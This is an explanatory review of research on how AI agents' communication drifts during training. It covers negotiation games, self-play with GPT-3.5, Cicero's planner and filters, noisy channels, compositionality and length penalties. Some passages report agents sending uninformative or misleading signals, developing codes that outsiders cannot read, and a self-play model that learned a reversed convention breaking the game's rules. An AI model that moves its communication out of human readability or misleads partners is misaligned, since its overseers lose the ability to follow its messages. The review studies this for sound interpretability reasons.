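To see what the symbols conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each agent's hidden values from the messages. Its predictions were 81% correct for one member of the prosocial pairs, compared with 20% for a baseline that saw no messages. In these pairs, one agent reported its values and the other worked out the best division. For the self-interested agents, the predictions were only 21% and 25% correct, and most of these agents' messages repeated a single symbol.

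A smaller game shows why interests matter. A hat and a book are on the table, and the listener decides who gets which. The hat is worth 8 points to the listener and the book 2. The speaker values the hat and the book at either 9 and 1 or 6 and 4, with equal chance, and only the speaker knows which.

| Speaker's values | Total if the speaker gets the hat | Total if the listener keeps the hat |
|---|---|---|
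| Hat 9, book 1 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Hat 6, book 4 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

If the agents share the total, an honest message raises their average to 11.5, from 10.5 when the listener always keeps the hat. Any symbol that happens to accompany the first set of values therefore helps both agents, and training reinforces it. If each agent earns only its own points, the listener does best to keep the hat whatever the message. If the listener did respond to messages, the speaker would learn to send the symbol for "hat 9" every time, because it gains from getting the hat in both cases. The symbol would then carry no information, and the listener would soon stop acting on it.

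Proposals don't have this problem because the rules enforce them. An agent that offers two peppers loses them if the partner accepts. Cheap talk doesn't reduce the sender's reward, commits the sender to nothing and can't be checked, according to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). The proposals in Cao and colleagues' experiment were binding and also had a meaning from the start, so the experiment can't show which property mattered more. The agents also had no memory of earlier games. Cao and colleagues suspect that self-interested agents might learn to use the symbols if they played repeatedly and could punish a partner for misleading them.

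The agents in the Facebook experiment also earned only their own points, yet they moved away from English. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. The Facebook agents already had a shared language, which they could alter a little at a time. They also scored zero unless their separate entries matched, so both gained from any wording that made clear who would get what. Cao and colleagues' agents did not need such wording, because accepting a proposal settled the division automatically. Opposed interests may therefore discourage agents from developing a code for their private values but not from developing one for the terms of a deal. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

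When agents did develop a code, it was specific to each pair. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one prosocial agent with five prosocial partners, and in one version the agents learned to communicate through symbols. The partners used the symbols very differently, even though they had all learned with the same agent, so someone who had worked out one pair's code would have had to start again with the next.

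### Self-play with a large language model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the books, hats and balls game 500 times. They kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model on them and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. Their main experiments used no human dialogues from the game.

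They varied how closely the players' interests aligned by giving each player a reward of X + λY, where X was the player's own points and Y its partner's. With λ at 0, players earned only their own points, as in the Facebook study. At 1, both earned the combined total, and at −1, one player's gain was the other's loss.

| Reward | Score in self-play, before and after | Score with people, before and at best | Change in the dialogues |
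|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | Shorter, with a smaller vocabulary |
| Shared total (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | Longer, with a stable or larger vocabulary |
| Own points minus partner's (λ = −1) | Always averages 0 | No deal in about 95% of early trials | Entries for the final division switched meaning |

In the first two rows, the model's scores with people rose along with its scores in self-play, which would be unlikely if it had moved to a private code. GPT-4, acting as a judge, also found contradictions or false claims about values in fewer messages, 27% before the model was trained for its own points and 6% afterwards. Most of the improvement in score came from learning to finish games, since the untrained model reached a deal with itself in only 7% of them. Liao and colleagues found little sign that its strategy had improved.

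They offer several reasons why the language stayed stable. Ten rounds may have been too few for drift, or a stronger language model may resist it better. Training the model only on its own text may also have helped, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that such training tends to keep a model close to its starting point.

The same results contain some warning signs. After ten rounds with a shared total, the model reached a deal in 91% of games with itself but in 64% of games with people. Liao and colleagues noticed that people sometimes did not read its very long messages to the end. The messages were in English, so their wording had not drifted far, but their length made them less useful to a human partner.

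In another test, Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on games that GPT-4 had played for its own points, then had it train through self-play. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, the model's score with itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. Drift would produce this pattern. When a model began with human dialogues instead, its score with people fell only slightly, from 5.7 to 5.5, but these were single runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

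In the strictly competitive game, the trained model reversed the meaning of its final entry. The rules required each player to end the game by entering the items it wanted for itself, but the model entered the items its partner should receive. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the first will take two books and the ball. The correct entries are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). If both players enter the other's share, the entries are swapped but still add up to the full collection, so the game counts them as a valid deal. If only one player does so, the entries don't add up.

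This is the same kind of swap as "hat" and "tent" in the two-word example, but in a model with excellent English. Neither player sees the other's entries, but both copies of the model had learned the same reversed convention. Liao and colleagues attribute the reversal to how few competitive games ended in a deal, which left the model learning from a small set of examples in which reversed entries happened to work. The model routinely failed to reach deals with GPT-4 and human players, who followed the rules as written.

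More recent projects train stronger negotiators. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, in new scenarios. It also did well against stronger opponents it had not met in training. This suggests that other models, at least, could understand it, since an agent that relied on a private code with its training partner should struggle with new opponents.

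*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists three difficulties in training negotiators: conversations that grow too long for the model's input, opponents that change during training, and a reward that has to balance correct formatting against good deals. Lewis and colleagues avoided the second difficulty by keeping the partner fixed. Direct measurements of how well people can still understand these newer agents are hard to find, and a high score doesn't show that they can.

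### Separating the decision from its wording

Another remedy is to avoid using the reward to train the wording. One part of the system decides what to offer and learns from the outcome. A separate part, trained only on human language, puts the offer into words.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built an early system of this kind. It reduces each incoming message to a short code called a dialogue act, so "Can you lower the price some? How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150). A learned policy then chooses the reply's act from fewer than ten types, and a price or a division of items to go with it. The system looks up a sentence that a person wrote for the same kind of act in a similar conversation, and fills in the new price. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of act, so it can't make the sentences ungrammatical.

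He and colleagues compared this design with agents that learned to choose individual words. They used the Facebook game and a new set of 6,682 human dialogues about items for sale on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. Separate agents learned to maximise their own gain, the fairness of the deal or the length of the conversation. People then chatted with them and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human their behaviour seemed.

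| Training | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, acts | Facebook game, words | Facebook game, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Rewarded for own gain | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Rewarded for fairness | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Rewarded for length | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

People scored 4.3 on Craigslist and 4.6 in the Facebook game. The agents that chose words had mostly learned to repeat themselves. On Craigslist, the three most frequent sentences of the agent rewarded for its own gain made up 82% of everything it wrote. For the other two agents, the figure was 100%.

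This comparison is also evidence about the Facebook safeguards. He and colleagues kept the partner fixed, and in the Facebook game they ran Lewis and colleagues' own code for the agents that chose words, but they left out the supervised updates. Two of those three agents still ended up repeating sentences such as "i need the ball." A fixed partner is therefore not enough to keep language varied and natural, and the supervised updates on human dialogues probably did much to keep it that way in the original study.

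The separation did not improve how the agents bargained. The agent that chose acts for its own gain learned to insist on its first offer and reached a deal with people in 22% of Craigslist chats, compared with 84% for the supervised version. He and colleagues blame the simulated partner, which tended to give in after a few refusals. They got a better balance by replacing the reward-trained policy with hand-written bargaining rules, such as splitting the difference on price, while a model of human dialogues chose the type of act. That agent reached a deal in 75% of chats and scored 3.6 for human-like behaviour.

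Meta, Facebook's parent company, applied the same principle on a much larger scale in Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then move simultaneously. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero pairs a planner that chooses moves with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that writes messages. The language model learned from almost 13 million messages in games between people. The planner passes it an "intent", which lists the planned moves for Cicero and the desired moves for the recipient. An intent in which Italy enters Bulgaria with Austria's support might become "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

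Cicero's planner learned through self-play without exchanging messages. A KL penalty kept its moves close to those predicted by a model of human play, which prevented it from developing a style that human allies would not recognise. In games with people, that model also took the conversation into account. The language model needed no such penalty against drift, because the results of games never changed its weights.

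Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked experts to judge messages written for 126 game situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of its messages fitted the agent's plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but no intent. The experts considered 37% of the messages written with intents notably good, compared with 29% of those written without them.

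Because each message reflected Cicero's real plan, it could reveal an attack to the intended victim. The language model also sometimes contradicted its instructions or wrote nonsense. Bakhtin and colleagues added filters for all these faults, but some errors still got through. One set of classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test, and a check against the intent rejected 24% of messages in another.

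While building Cicero's filters, Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that such classifiers could reject detailed plans and let through bland replies such as "ok". They adjusted the classifiers to limit this effect. Cicero's language model did not learn from the filters' decisions, so the filters could remove messages without changing how it wrote.

Intents also limited what Cicero could talk about. They described moves, so the planner had little control over asking questions, explaining a decision or revealing information at a useful moment. A richer set of intents would give it more control, but Bakhtin and colleagues note that such a set would be harder to label in human messages and for the planner to choose from.

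Agents can also turn the decisions themselves into a code if both sides keep learning. Cao and colleagues saw signs of this among prosocial agents that could exchange only proposals. When these agents had a full ten turns, they did better than agents that could not communicate, apparently because they had begun to use some proposals to signal their values. Putting each decision into flawless English would not prevent this, because the partner could learn to take an offer of two peppers as a statement about cherries while a reader would see an ordinary offer. The agents built by He and colleagues trained against a fixed partner, and Cicero's language model learned only from people, so neither system could develop such a code in its messages.

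## How do agents change their code when symbols are lost or altered at random?

In most of the negotiation experiments, the channel delivered every message unchanged. When agents train over a noisy channel instead, they learn to spread information over more of the message, so the listener can still understand it if part is lost or altered. Some also develop more regular codes, in which similar objects get similar messages.

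### Masked symbols

Suppose the agents in the game with a hat and a tent use a channel that erases each word with probability q. If at least one copy of "hat" arrives, the listener picks correctly and both agents earn +1. If none arrives, the listener has to guess, which earns 0 on average. A speaker that sends n copies therefore earns an average of

1 − qⁿ.

When each symbol has an independent 50% chance of being lost, the probability that at least one copy arrives is 0.5 with one copy, 0.75 with two and 0.94 with four. Messages with more copies lead to higher reward on average, so policy-gradient training makes them more likely.

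Vital and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy in a harder game that used photographs from ImageNet. They trained some pairs of agents over a clean channel and others over channels that masked each of a message's ten symbols with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. They then tested the pairs on new photographs. The table gives the results with 4,096 candidates, where a random guess would be right 0.02% of the time. "Noisy" pairs trained with 50% masking.

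| Candidates in training | Clean test: clean pairs | Clean test: noisy pairs | 50% masking: clean pairs | 50% masking: noisy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 27% | 1% | 14% |
| 64 | 79% | 67% | 5% | 33% |
| 256 | 94% | 91% | 6% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 97% | 6% | 68% |

For pairs that trained with 1,024 candidates, practice with noise cost nothing on the clean channel and raised accuracy from 6% to 68% on the noisy one. For pairs that trained with only 16, it lowered accuracy on the clean channel from 39% to 27%. (The paper's text compares 27% with 67%, but the 67% comes from an easier test with 1,024 candidates.)

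To look for redundancy more directly, Vital and colleagues hid a fixed number of symbols, from none to five, and averaged the accuracy over ten choices of positions. If every symbol matters, accuracy should drop when even one is hidden. The clean pairs' accuracy fell to about 75% with one symbol hidden, while the noisy pairs' accuracy was still about 75% with five hidden. In the clean pairs' code, the first symbol seemed to matter more than any other.

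These tests measure the two agents together. A listener trained on a clean channel never saw the mark for a missing symbol, so it may fail even when the remaining symbols identify the photograph. Long messages can also be redundant by accident. If a speaker gave every photograph a random string of ten symbols, a listener that knew the whole list could pick correctly about 92% of the time with 50% masking, because four surviving symbols almost always fit only one of the 4,096 candidates.

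Real agents can't memorise strings for photographs they have never seen, so 92% is not a realistic target. But the calculation shows that a score of 6% doesn't prove that the clean pairs' messages lacked redundancy. Training a new listener on masked messages from a clean pair's speaker would show how much of the improvement came from the speaker and how much from the listener.

The amount of noise in training made little difference. All three kinds of noisy pairs did almost as well with 25% masking as with none, and their accuracy fell to between 30% and 40% with 75% masking. They were robust only to missing symbols. When Vital and colleagues distorted what the agents saw but left the messages intact, the noisy pairs did no better than the clean ones.

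### Why replacement noise can favour regular codes

When a channel swaps symbols instead of masking them, the listener can't tell which ones to ignore. A code can still limit the error if a wrong symbol leads to a nearly correct answer. Kuciński and colleagues prove that compositional codes do this best under certain conditions.

Their example uses red and green squares and circles. In the compositional code, the first letter gives the shape and the second gives the colour. The other code swaps the messages for the two circles. The table shows what happens if each letter has a 10% chance of changing into the other letter. The errors are the same whichever object the speaker describes.

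| What the channel changes | Probability | Features wrong, compositional code | Features wrong, swapped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| First letter only | 9% | 1 | 2 |
| Second letter only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Both letters | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.28 |

For any error rate ε, the listener gets an average of 2ε features wrong with the compositional code and 3ε − 2ε² with the swapped one. The compositional code's advantage is the difference,

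ε(1 − 2ε).

The advantage is zero without noise, so agents on a clean channel have no reason to prefer either code. It is positive for any error rate between 0 and 50%. At 50%, the received letters are random, so the code makes no difference.

The theorem extends this result to larger codes. It assumes at least two features, a message with one symbol per feature, and an alphabet with as many symbols as each feature has values. The speaker must give every object its own message, and the listener must decode whatever arrives as if it were correct. Training minimises

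J = E[H(ρ)],

where ρ is the number of features the listener gets wrong and H is any penalty that grows with each further mistake. If the error rate is below (k − 1)/k for an alphabet of k symbols, the codes with the lowest J are exactly the compositional ones.

The proof depends on agents getting partial credit. If they score +1 when every feature is right and −1 otherwise, the two codes in the example tie, because both succeed only when the whole message arrives intact, which happens 81% of the time. Referential games usually use this all-or-nothing scoring. A nearly correct message can still help the listener, but only if no other candidate fits it better.

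Under the theorem, the agents also have no spare messages, so they can't add redundancy. Kuciński and colleagues define compositionality strictly, so that changing one feature changes exactly one symbol. In such a code, two valid messages can differ in a single symbol. Replacing that symbol can turn one message into the other, and the receiver can't detect or correct the error.

With longer messages, agents can make fewer errors by giving up strict compositionality. If the speaker in the example writes each letter three times and the listener takes the majority, the average number of wrong features falls from 0.20 to 0.056. A reader can still find the shape in one half of the message and the colour in the other. Other error-correcting codes mix several features into the same symbol, which makes them harder to read. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that noise could favour such codes over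 compositional ones when their assumptions don't hold.

Even a perfectly regular code may not follow human categories. Kuciński and colleagues randomly regrouped the combinations of shape and colour under new labels and trained the listener to recover those labels. The agents' codes became compositional for the new labels instead of for shape and colour. Noise can therefore encourage a code with separate parts, but the training objective determines what those parts mean.

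### How much more regular the codes became

To measure regularity, Kuciński and colleagues used topographic similarity, which is higher when similar objects get similar messages. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the number of features that differ and the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one message into the other. Over the six pairs of objects in the example, the compositional code scores 1 and the swapped code scores −0.5. A random code of the size used in the main experiment would score less than 0.2 on average.

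That experiment used images of four shapes in four colours. The speaker sent two symbols from an alphabet of five, which allowed 25 possible messages for the 16 combinations. Kuciński and colleagues trained 100 pairs of agents from different random starts at each noise level.

| Noise | Topographic similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 97% |
| 4% | 0.80 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 89% |
| 16% | 0.84 | 84% |
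| 20% | 0.80 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 59% |

The rise from 0.79 to 0.87 is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.76 to 0.82 and 0.84 to 0.90) do not overlap. The pattern was similar on a second set of images, where regularity peaked at 12% noise. But most of the regularity appeared even without noise. Kuciński and colleagues attribute much of this regularity to the design of the listener, which has separate outputs for shape and colour and learns from its errors on each.

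Regularity fell at high noise levels partly because more pairs failed to learn a good code. At 10% noise, 80 of the 100 pairs exceeded 85% accuracy, and their average topographic similarity was 0.91. At 30% noise, only four pairs exceeded 85% accuracy. Noise seems to make successful codes more regular but rarer, although looking only at the successful pairs may exaggerate the gain in regularity.

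The best amount of noise also depended on the set-up. With an alphabet of eight, noise of up to 8% did not help, and topographic similarity peaked at 0.88 with 24% noise. With an alphabet of four, which left no spare messages, noise made training less stable and had no clear benefit.

How the noise was added mattered even more. In the main experiment, the noise changed the speaker's probabilities for each symbol before the speaker drew one. When Kuciński and colleagues instead scrambled symbols after the speaker had chosen them, which is closer to a real faulty channel, the useful noise levels were about ten times lower. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much noise would help in another system.

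These agents also had more guidance than agents that learn from reward. They trained on the correct features, and the speaker received detailed information on how to adjust its symbols, because training passed the listener's errors back through the channel. A speaker trained with REINFORCE receives only a single number for the whole message. Kuciński and colleagues list reinforcement learning as future work.

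### Noise in the channel and noise in the speaker

Redundancy makes messages longer than they need to be, whereas people tend to shorten what they say often, a tendency known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *On the Relationship between Zipf’s Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise* (Ueda and Washio, 2021) tested whether noise could produce this tendency.

Ueda and Washio trained a speaker to describe one of 256 inputs, some much more common than others, in a message of up to 40 symbols. The speaker learned by a method like REINFORCE, while the listener learned from the correct answer. In separate experiments, the researchers added noise to the speaker's internal memory, the listener's internal memory or the channel. The channel noise replaced each symbol with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. They switched all noise off for testing.

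The table gives the correlation between how common an input was and how long its message was, at three rising levels of noise. A positive number means that common inputs got longer messages, the opposite of Zipf's law. The last column gives the number of runs that reached 99% accuracy, and Ueda and Washio analysed only those runs.

| Where the noise was | Correlation | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
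| Nowhere | 0.327 | 11 of 16 |
| In the speaker | 0.113, 0.109, 0.008 | 7 of 16, 8 of 16, 6 of 32 |
| In the listener | 0.273, 0.280, 0.268 | 7 of 16, 4 of 32, 5 of 16 |
| In the channel | 0.261, 0.236, 0.249 | 9 of 16, 6 of 32, 7 of 32 |

Adding noise to the speaker weakened the code's tendency to use longer messages for common inputs, but did not reverse it. At the highest noise level, the correlation between an input's frequency and the length of its message was indistinguishable from zero. Ueda and Washio suggest that the noise builds up in the speaker's memory as it writes, which makes long messages hard to produce consistently.

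Noise in the channel reduced the correlation only slightly and mainly made the messages more redundant. Ueda and Washio measured redundancy by replacing the symbol at each position with every other symbol in turn and counting how often the listener's answer became wrong. The more noise the agents had trained with, the less often a single replacement caused a wrong answer.

This result helps separate drift toward repetition from drift toward shorthand. Random replacement gave these agents a reason to repeat themselves but little reason to develop shorthand, which is more likely when longer messages are penalized. Agents trained with noise often failed, so in several conditions the correlations cover only a minority of runs. Ueda and Washio also mildly penalized very long messages to keep training stable, which may have affected message lengths in every condition.

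### When the listener can answer back

Besides relying on redundancy, people who miss a word can ask for it again. Nikolaus (2024), in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, let agents do the same. The speaker described one of two objects in ten symbols, and the channel replaced some of them with a visible noise mark. After each symbol, the listener could send back a 0 or 1 before the speaker chose the next symbol.

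Pairs with this feedback picked the right object more often than pairs without it at every noise level. The advantage grew until 70% of the symbols were masked, then shrank at 90%. On a clean channel, both did about equally well. Feedback also improved accuracy under noise in a second game, where the agents had to pick out an object in a photograph of an ordinary scene.

In the run that Nikolaus analysed in detail, the listener's two signals were unrelated to whether the previous symbol had gone missing, so neither served as a request to repeat it. Early in a message, the signals often repeated the symbol that had just arrived, which may have served as a confirmation. They also depended on the features of the two objects. The speaker could see only the target, so the listener may have been telling it something about the other object.

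In a further test, Nikolaus trained listeners to report only missing symbols. These speaker-listener pairs did better than pairs without feedback but worse than pairs that had developed their own signals. A designer who wants readable exchanges might therefore have to give up some accuracy to keep the feedback simple.

Feedback lowered topographic similarity considerably, even though accuracy under noise went up. The agents' messages may still have had structure. With feedback, the speaker can describe the same object differently depending on the alternative, as a person might say "the red one" in one situation and "the round one" in another. Topographic similarity compares each message with the features of its own object and ignores the alternative, so such flexibility would lower the score. Either way, an outside reader would need both sides of the exchange to follow it.

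### Learning what to say together with what to do

Engineers usually protect messages from noise in a separate step. The sender decides what to say, an error-correcting code adds extra symbols, and the receiver uses these to repair the message before reading it. Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Communications*, compared this approach with agents that learn to do the task and protect their messages at the same time.

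A blind scout had to reach a treasure on a grid, helped by a guide that could see the grid but not move. At each step, the guide sent a short signal over a noisy channel, and the scout chose one of 16 moves. Both agents lost a point for every step until the scout reached the treasure.

For the separate approach, Tung and colleagues first trained a single agent to find the treasure without any noise. They then sent its moves using a standard Hamming code, which adds three check bits to each four-bit move so that the receiver can correct any one wrong bit. But if each bit has a 20% chance of flipping, two or more of the seven flip in 42% of messages, and the scout then always makes the wrong move.

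On average, the agents that learned everything together needed fewer steps on all three channels Tung and colleagues tried: one that flipped bits, one with continuous background noise, and one with occasional bursts of interference. In one example, two of the seven bits flipped, but the scout still made a move similar to the best one. With the Hamming code, a similar failure led the scout to make a very different move, which added a step.

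As with the compositional code in the red and green example, errors in the learned code tend to lead to nearly correct results. Tung and colleagues got part of this benefit by manually assigning similar codewords to similar moves before adding the Hamming code. The Hamming code assigns exactly eight received strings to each move, but the learned code divided the possible signals unevenly, which lets the agents protect some moves better than others.

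When Tung and colleagues used the Hamming code to send the moves of a planner that always took the shortest path, the combination outperformed both learned systems, so the comparison does not show that the Hamming code was the weak point. In a simpler test without the grid, where the only task was to transmit bits over a channel with background noise, the best learned code beat the Hamming code by an average of 3.7 decibels, which is roughly equivalent to needing less than half the signal power for the same error rate.

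Keeping the error protection separate makes the messages easier to read. An engineer can remove the check bits and see which move the guide chose, whereas the learned code mixes the move and its protection together. Separate protection could also work for agents that write English, because they have little reason to change their wording to cope with noise if an error-correcting code below the level of words repairs nearly all the damage. This requires control over both ends of the channel, and it would not help against a filter that deliberately blocks words.

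### What these results imply for English

The agents in these five studies started without a language, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift from English, which already has some redundancy. Tung and colleagues cite an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English is about 75% redundant. But much of that redundancy is in spelling and grammar, and it may not help a listener recover the one word that identifies a picture.

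Suppose the target is the only one of two pictures with a hat, and also the only one with a ball. The speaker has five words, and the channel erases each with probability q. If the two agents earn +1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one, and the listener guesses when no useful word arrives, three possible messages earn the following rewards on average:

| Message | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
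| "jenny is wearing a hat" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "jenny in hat with ball" | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| "hat hat hat hat hat" | almost 1 | 0.97 |

Mentioning the ball and repeating "hat" both make the message more redundant, but only the repetition abandons English grammar completely. At 10% erasure, mentioning the ball gives most of the possible gain, and repeating "hat" adds only about 0.01, which even a weak KL penalty could outweigh. At 50%, repetition adds 0.22. The direction of drift may therefore depend on the noise level and on whether the agent can add a second useful detail in ordinary English.

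## What do limits on length and vocabulary do to the code?

Limits on length and vocabulary can make an invented code more regular, because they leave less room for arbitrary conventions. When agents communicate in English, the same limits tend to make their messages harder to read, because the words that agents can drop without losing reward often help a human reader.

Here, a channel's capacity means the number of different messages it can carry, which is V<sup>L</sup> for messages of L symbols from a vocabulary of V. If there are fewer messages than meanings, some meanings must share a message. Suppose every round uses the same ten pictures, each equally likely to be the target, and the speaker can send one of four words. The listener can give only one answer to each word, so even perfect agents succeed in at most 40% of rounds on average. If each message has two words, there are 16 possible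 messages, enough for all ten pictures.

### What agents do when length is free

Agents may use long messages even when short ones would be enough. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker to tell a listener which of 1,000 inputs it had received. The inputs had very unequal frequencies, as words do in human languages. The most common came up in 13% of rounds, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. In the version most like a human language, the speaker had 40 symbols, one of which ended the message, and could use up to 30 per message. Messages of up to three symbols, including the end symbol, would have been enough, since they allow 1 + 39 + 39² = 1,561 possibilities. The agents instead used messages close to the maximum length, and gave the most common inputs the longest ones, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation.

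Chaabouni and colleagues traced this preference for long messages to the listener. Untrained speakers did not have it and chose symbols as a random generator would. The researchers then fed several codes to untrained listeners and measured how far apart the messages were in the listeners' internal states. The trained speakers' long messages were the furthest apart, so they were the easiest to distinguish even before the listeners were trained. Training did not penalize extra symbols, so the speakers had no incentive to drop them.

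Chaabouni and colleagues next penalised the speaker for length by adding α × (number of symbols) to the error that training minimises. Messages became much shorter, and common inputs now got the shortest ones. But fewer runs succeeded, and fewer still as α rose. In a version with 1,000 symbols, the code came close to the shortest possible at α = 1, but at larger values the agents never learned to communicate.

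Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, changed both agents. Their "lazy" speaker paid a charge per symbol that depended on how well the pair was doing:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10.

The length penalty is below 0.001 at 90% accuracy and about 0.06 at 99%, so the agents could explore long messages first and shorten them later. The "impatient" listener guessed after every symbol, and the agents were trained to reduce the average error over all its guesses. This rewarded the speaker for putting useful information early in the message.

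| Code for 1,000 inputs | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| The 1,000 most common English words, in letters | 3.7 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 3.8 |
| Constant length penalty, α = 0.5 | 7.2 |
| No pressure on length | 29.4 |

In experiments by Rita and colleagues, ordinary agents also wrote messages of nearly 30 symbols, but only about three symbols, at the end of the message, affected the listener's answer. The rest were padding and, unlike the redundancy that agents learn under noise, did not protect the symbols that mattered.

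The lazy speaker did not shorten its messages when it trained with an ordinary listener. Shorter messages reduced accuracy, and the drop in accuracy turned off the length penalty. The constant penalty used by Chaabouni and colleagues did shorten messages with an ordinary listener, probably because it stayed on when accuracy fell. This may also be why so many of their runs failed.

### When a limit makes an invented code regular

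A short code may still be hard for an outsider to work out. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) looked for restrictions that would make agents give each symbol a consistent meaning. An answerer saw one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner had to find out two of these features, such as colour and shape. Each agent sent one symbol per round for two rounds, and both learned through REINFORCE.

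The agents trained on 80% of the objects. The rest were new combinations of familiar features, and guessing would get both features right about 6% of the time.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both features right, training objects | Both features right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
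| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It could send 4,096 (64²) different pairs of symbols, so it used particular pairs as names for whole objects, which left new objects without names.

The agents developed a code that was hard to read even when the questioner had one symbol per feature and the answerer had one per value, 12 in all. The questioner announced both features with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two symbols as a joint code for the pair of values, so the answerer's second symbol had no meaning without its first.

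In the last version, the answerer could send only 16 (4²) pairs of symbols, the same as the number of possible answers about two features. It also had no memory of the first round, so it could not change a symbol's meaning between rounds. The questioner now used one symbol for shape, one for colour and one for style. After the colour question, the answerer's symbol "1" always meant blue. A person could follow these exchanges, but only with a small table of symbols.

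Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary and removed its memory at the same time, so their results can't show whether either change alone would have been enough. The test set was also small, with about 13 objects.

The rise in accuracy doesn't prove that agents need a regular code to describe new objects. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it extended to new combinations, though new agents learned compositional codes more easily. Galke and Raviv describe a later reanalysis that attributed the lack of correlation to the measure of compositionality, which gave low scores to regular codes that had several forms for one meaning.

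Too tight a limit can also prevent a regular code, because a regular code needs longer messages. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with five shapes and five colours. Numbering all 25 combinations takes five binary digits, or bits. A code that keeps shape and colour separate needs three bits for each, or six in total, but the agents have to remember only ten items, the five shapes and five colours, instead of 25.

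In their experiment, agents described six features with ten values each, which makes a million combinations. Numbering them all takes 20 bits, while separate codes for the features take four bits each, or 24. Resnick and colleagues tried every length from 19 to 25 bits:

- **With 20 bits or fewer**, no pair learned the task.
- **With 22 bits**, some pairs succeeded, but their codes had to mix features, because there was no room for six separate groups of four bits.
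- **With 24 bits**, perfectly compositional codes appeared.

Resnick and colleagues also expected small networks to fail and large ones to memorise the examples instead of finding a regular code. They confirmed only the first prediction. Networks with fewer than about 366,000 parameters sometimes failed even with enough bits, but those with up to 1.5 million tended to find regular codes. One network with about 970,000 parameters memorised its examples, scoring 100% on them and 0% on new combinations, but this was rare. Like the agents of Kuciński and colleagues, these agents did not learn from reward alone, so the same thresholds might not hold for agents that do.

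### What a charge per word does to English

A speaker that already writes English has a regular code to begin with, and a charge for length gives it a reason to leave parts out. Suppose each word costs c. With a KL penalty of strength β, the formula for the anchored solution becomes

π(m) ∝ π0(m)·exp((R(m) − c·|m|)/β),

where |m| is the number of words. Each extra word divides a message's odds by exp(c/β).

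Suppose that "jenny is wearing a hat" and "jenny hat" earn the same task reward, and that the reference model sends the first once in 100 messages and the second once in 10,000. The full sentence is three words longer. With a KL weight β of 0.1 and a length penalty of 0.1 per word, it is still about five times as likely as the short one. If the length penalty doubles, the short version becomes about four times as likely as the full sentence. Without a KL penalty, even a tiny length penalty would lead the agent to send only the shortest successful message. A channel that lost the whole message whenever it blocked a single word would penalize length in a similar way.

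*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) tested such a penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model learned through reinforcement learning to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events had two correct wordings, one shorter than the other, such as a sentence with or without the optional word "that".

Without a KL penalty, every length penalty tested made the model choose the shorter form over 98% of the time in the two constructions with an optional "that". With a KL penalty, the preference for short forms grew more gradually as the length penalty rose. With neither penalty, this preference ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed, which fits the idea that wording drifts when reward doesn't depend on it.

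The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", which were not part of this training. Of four less closely related constructions, only possessives showed the same shift, and only without the KL penalty.

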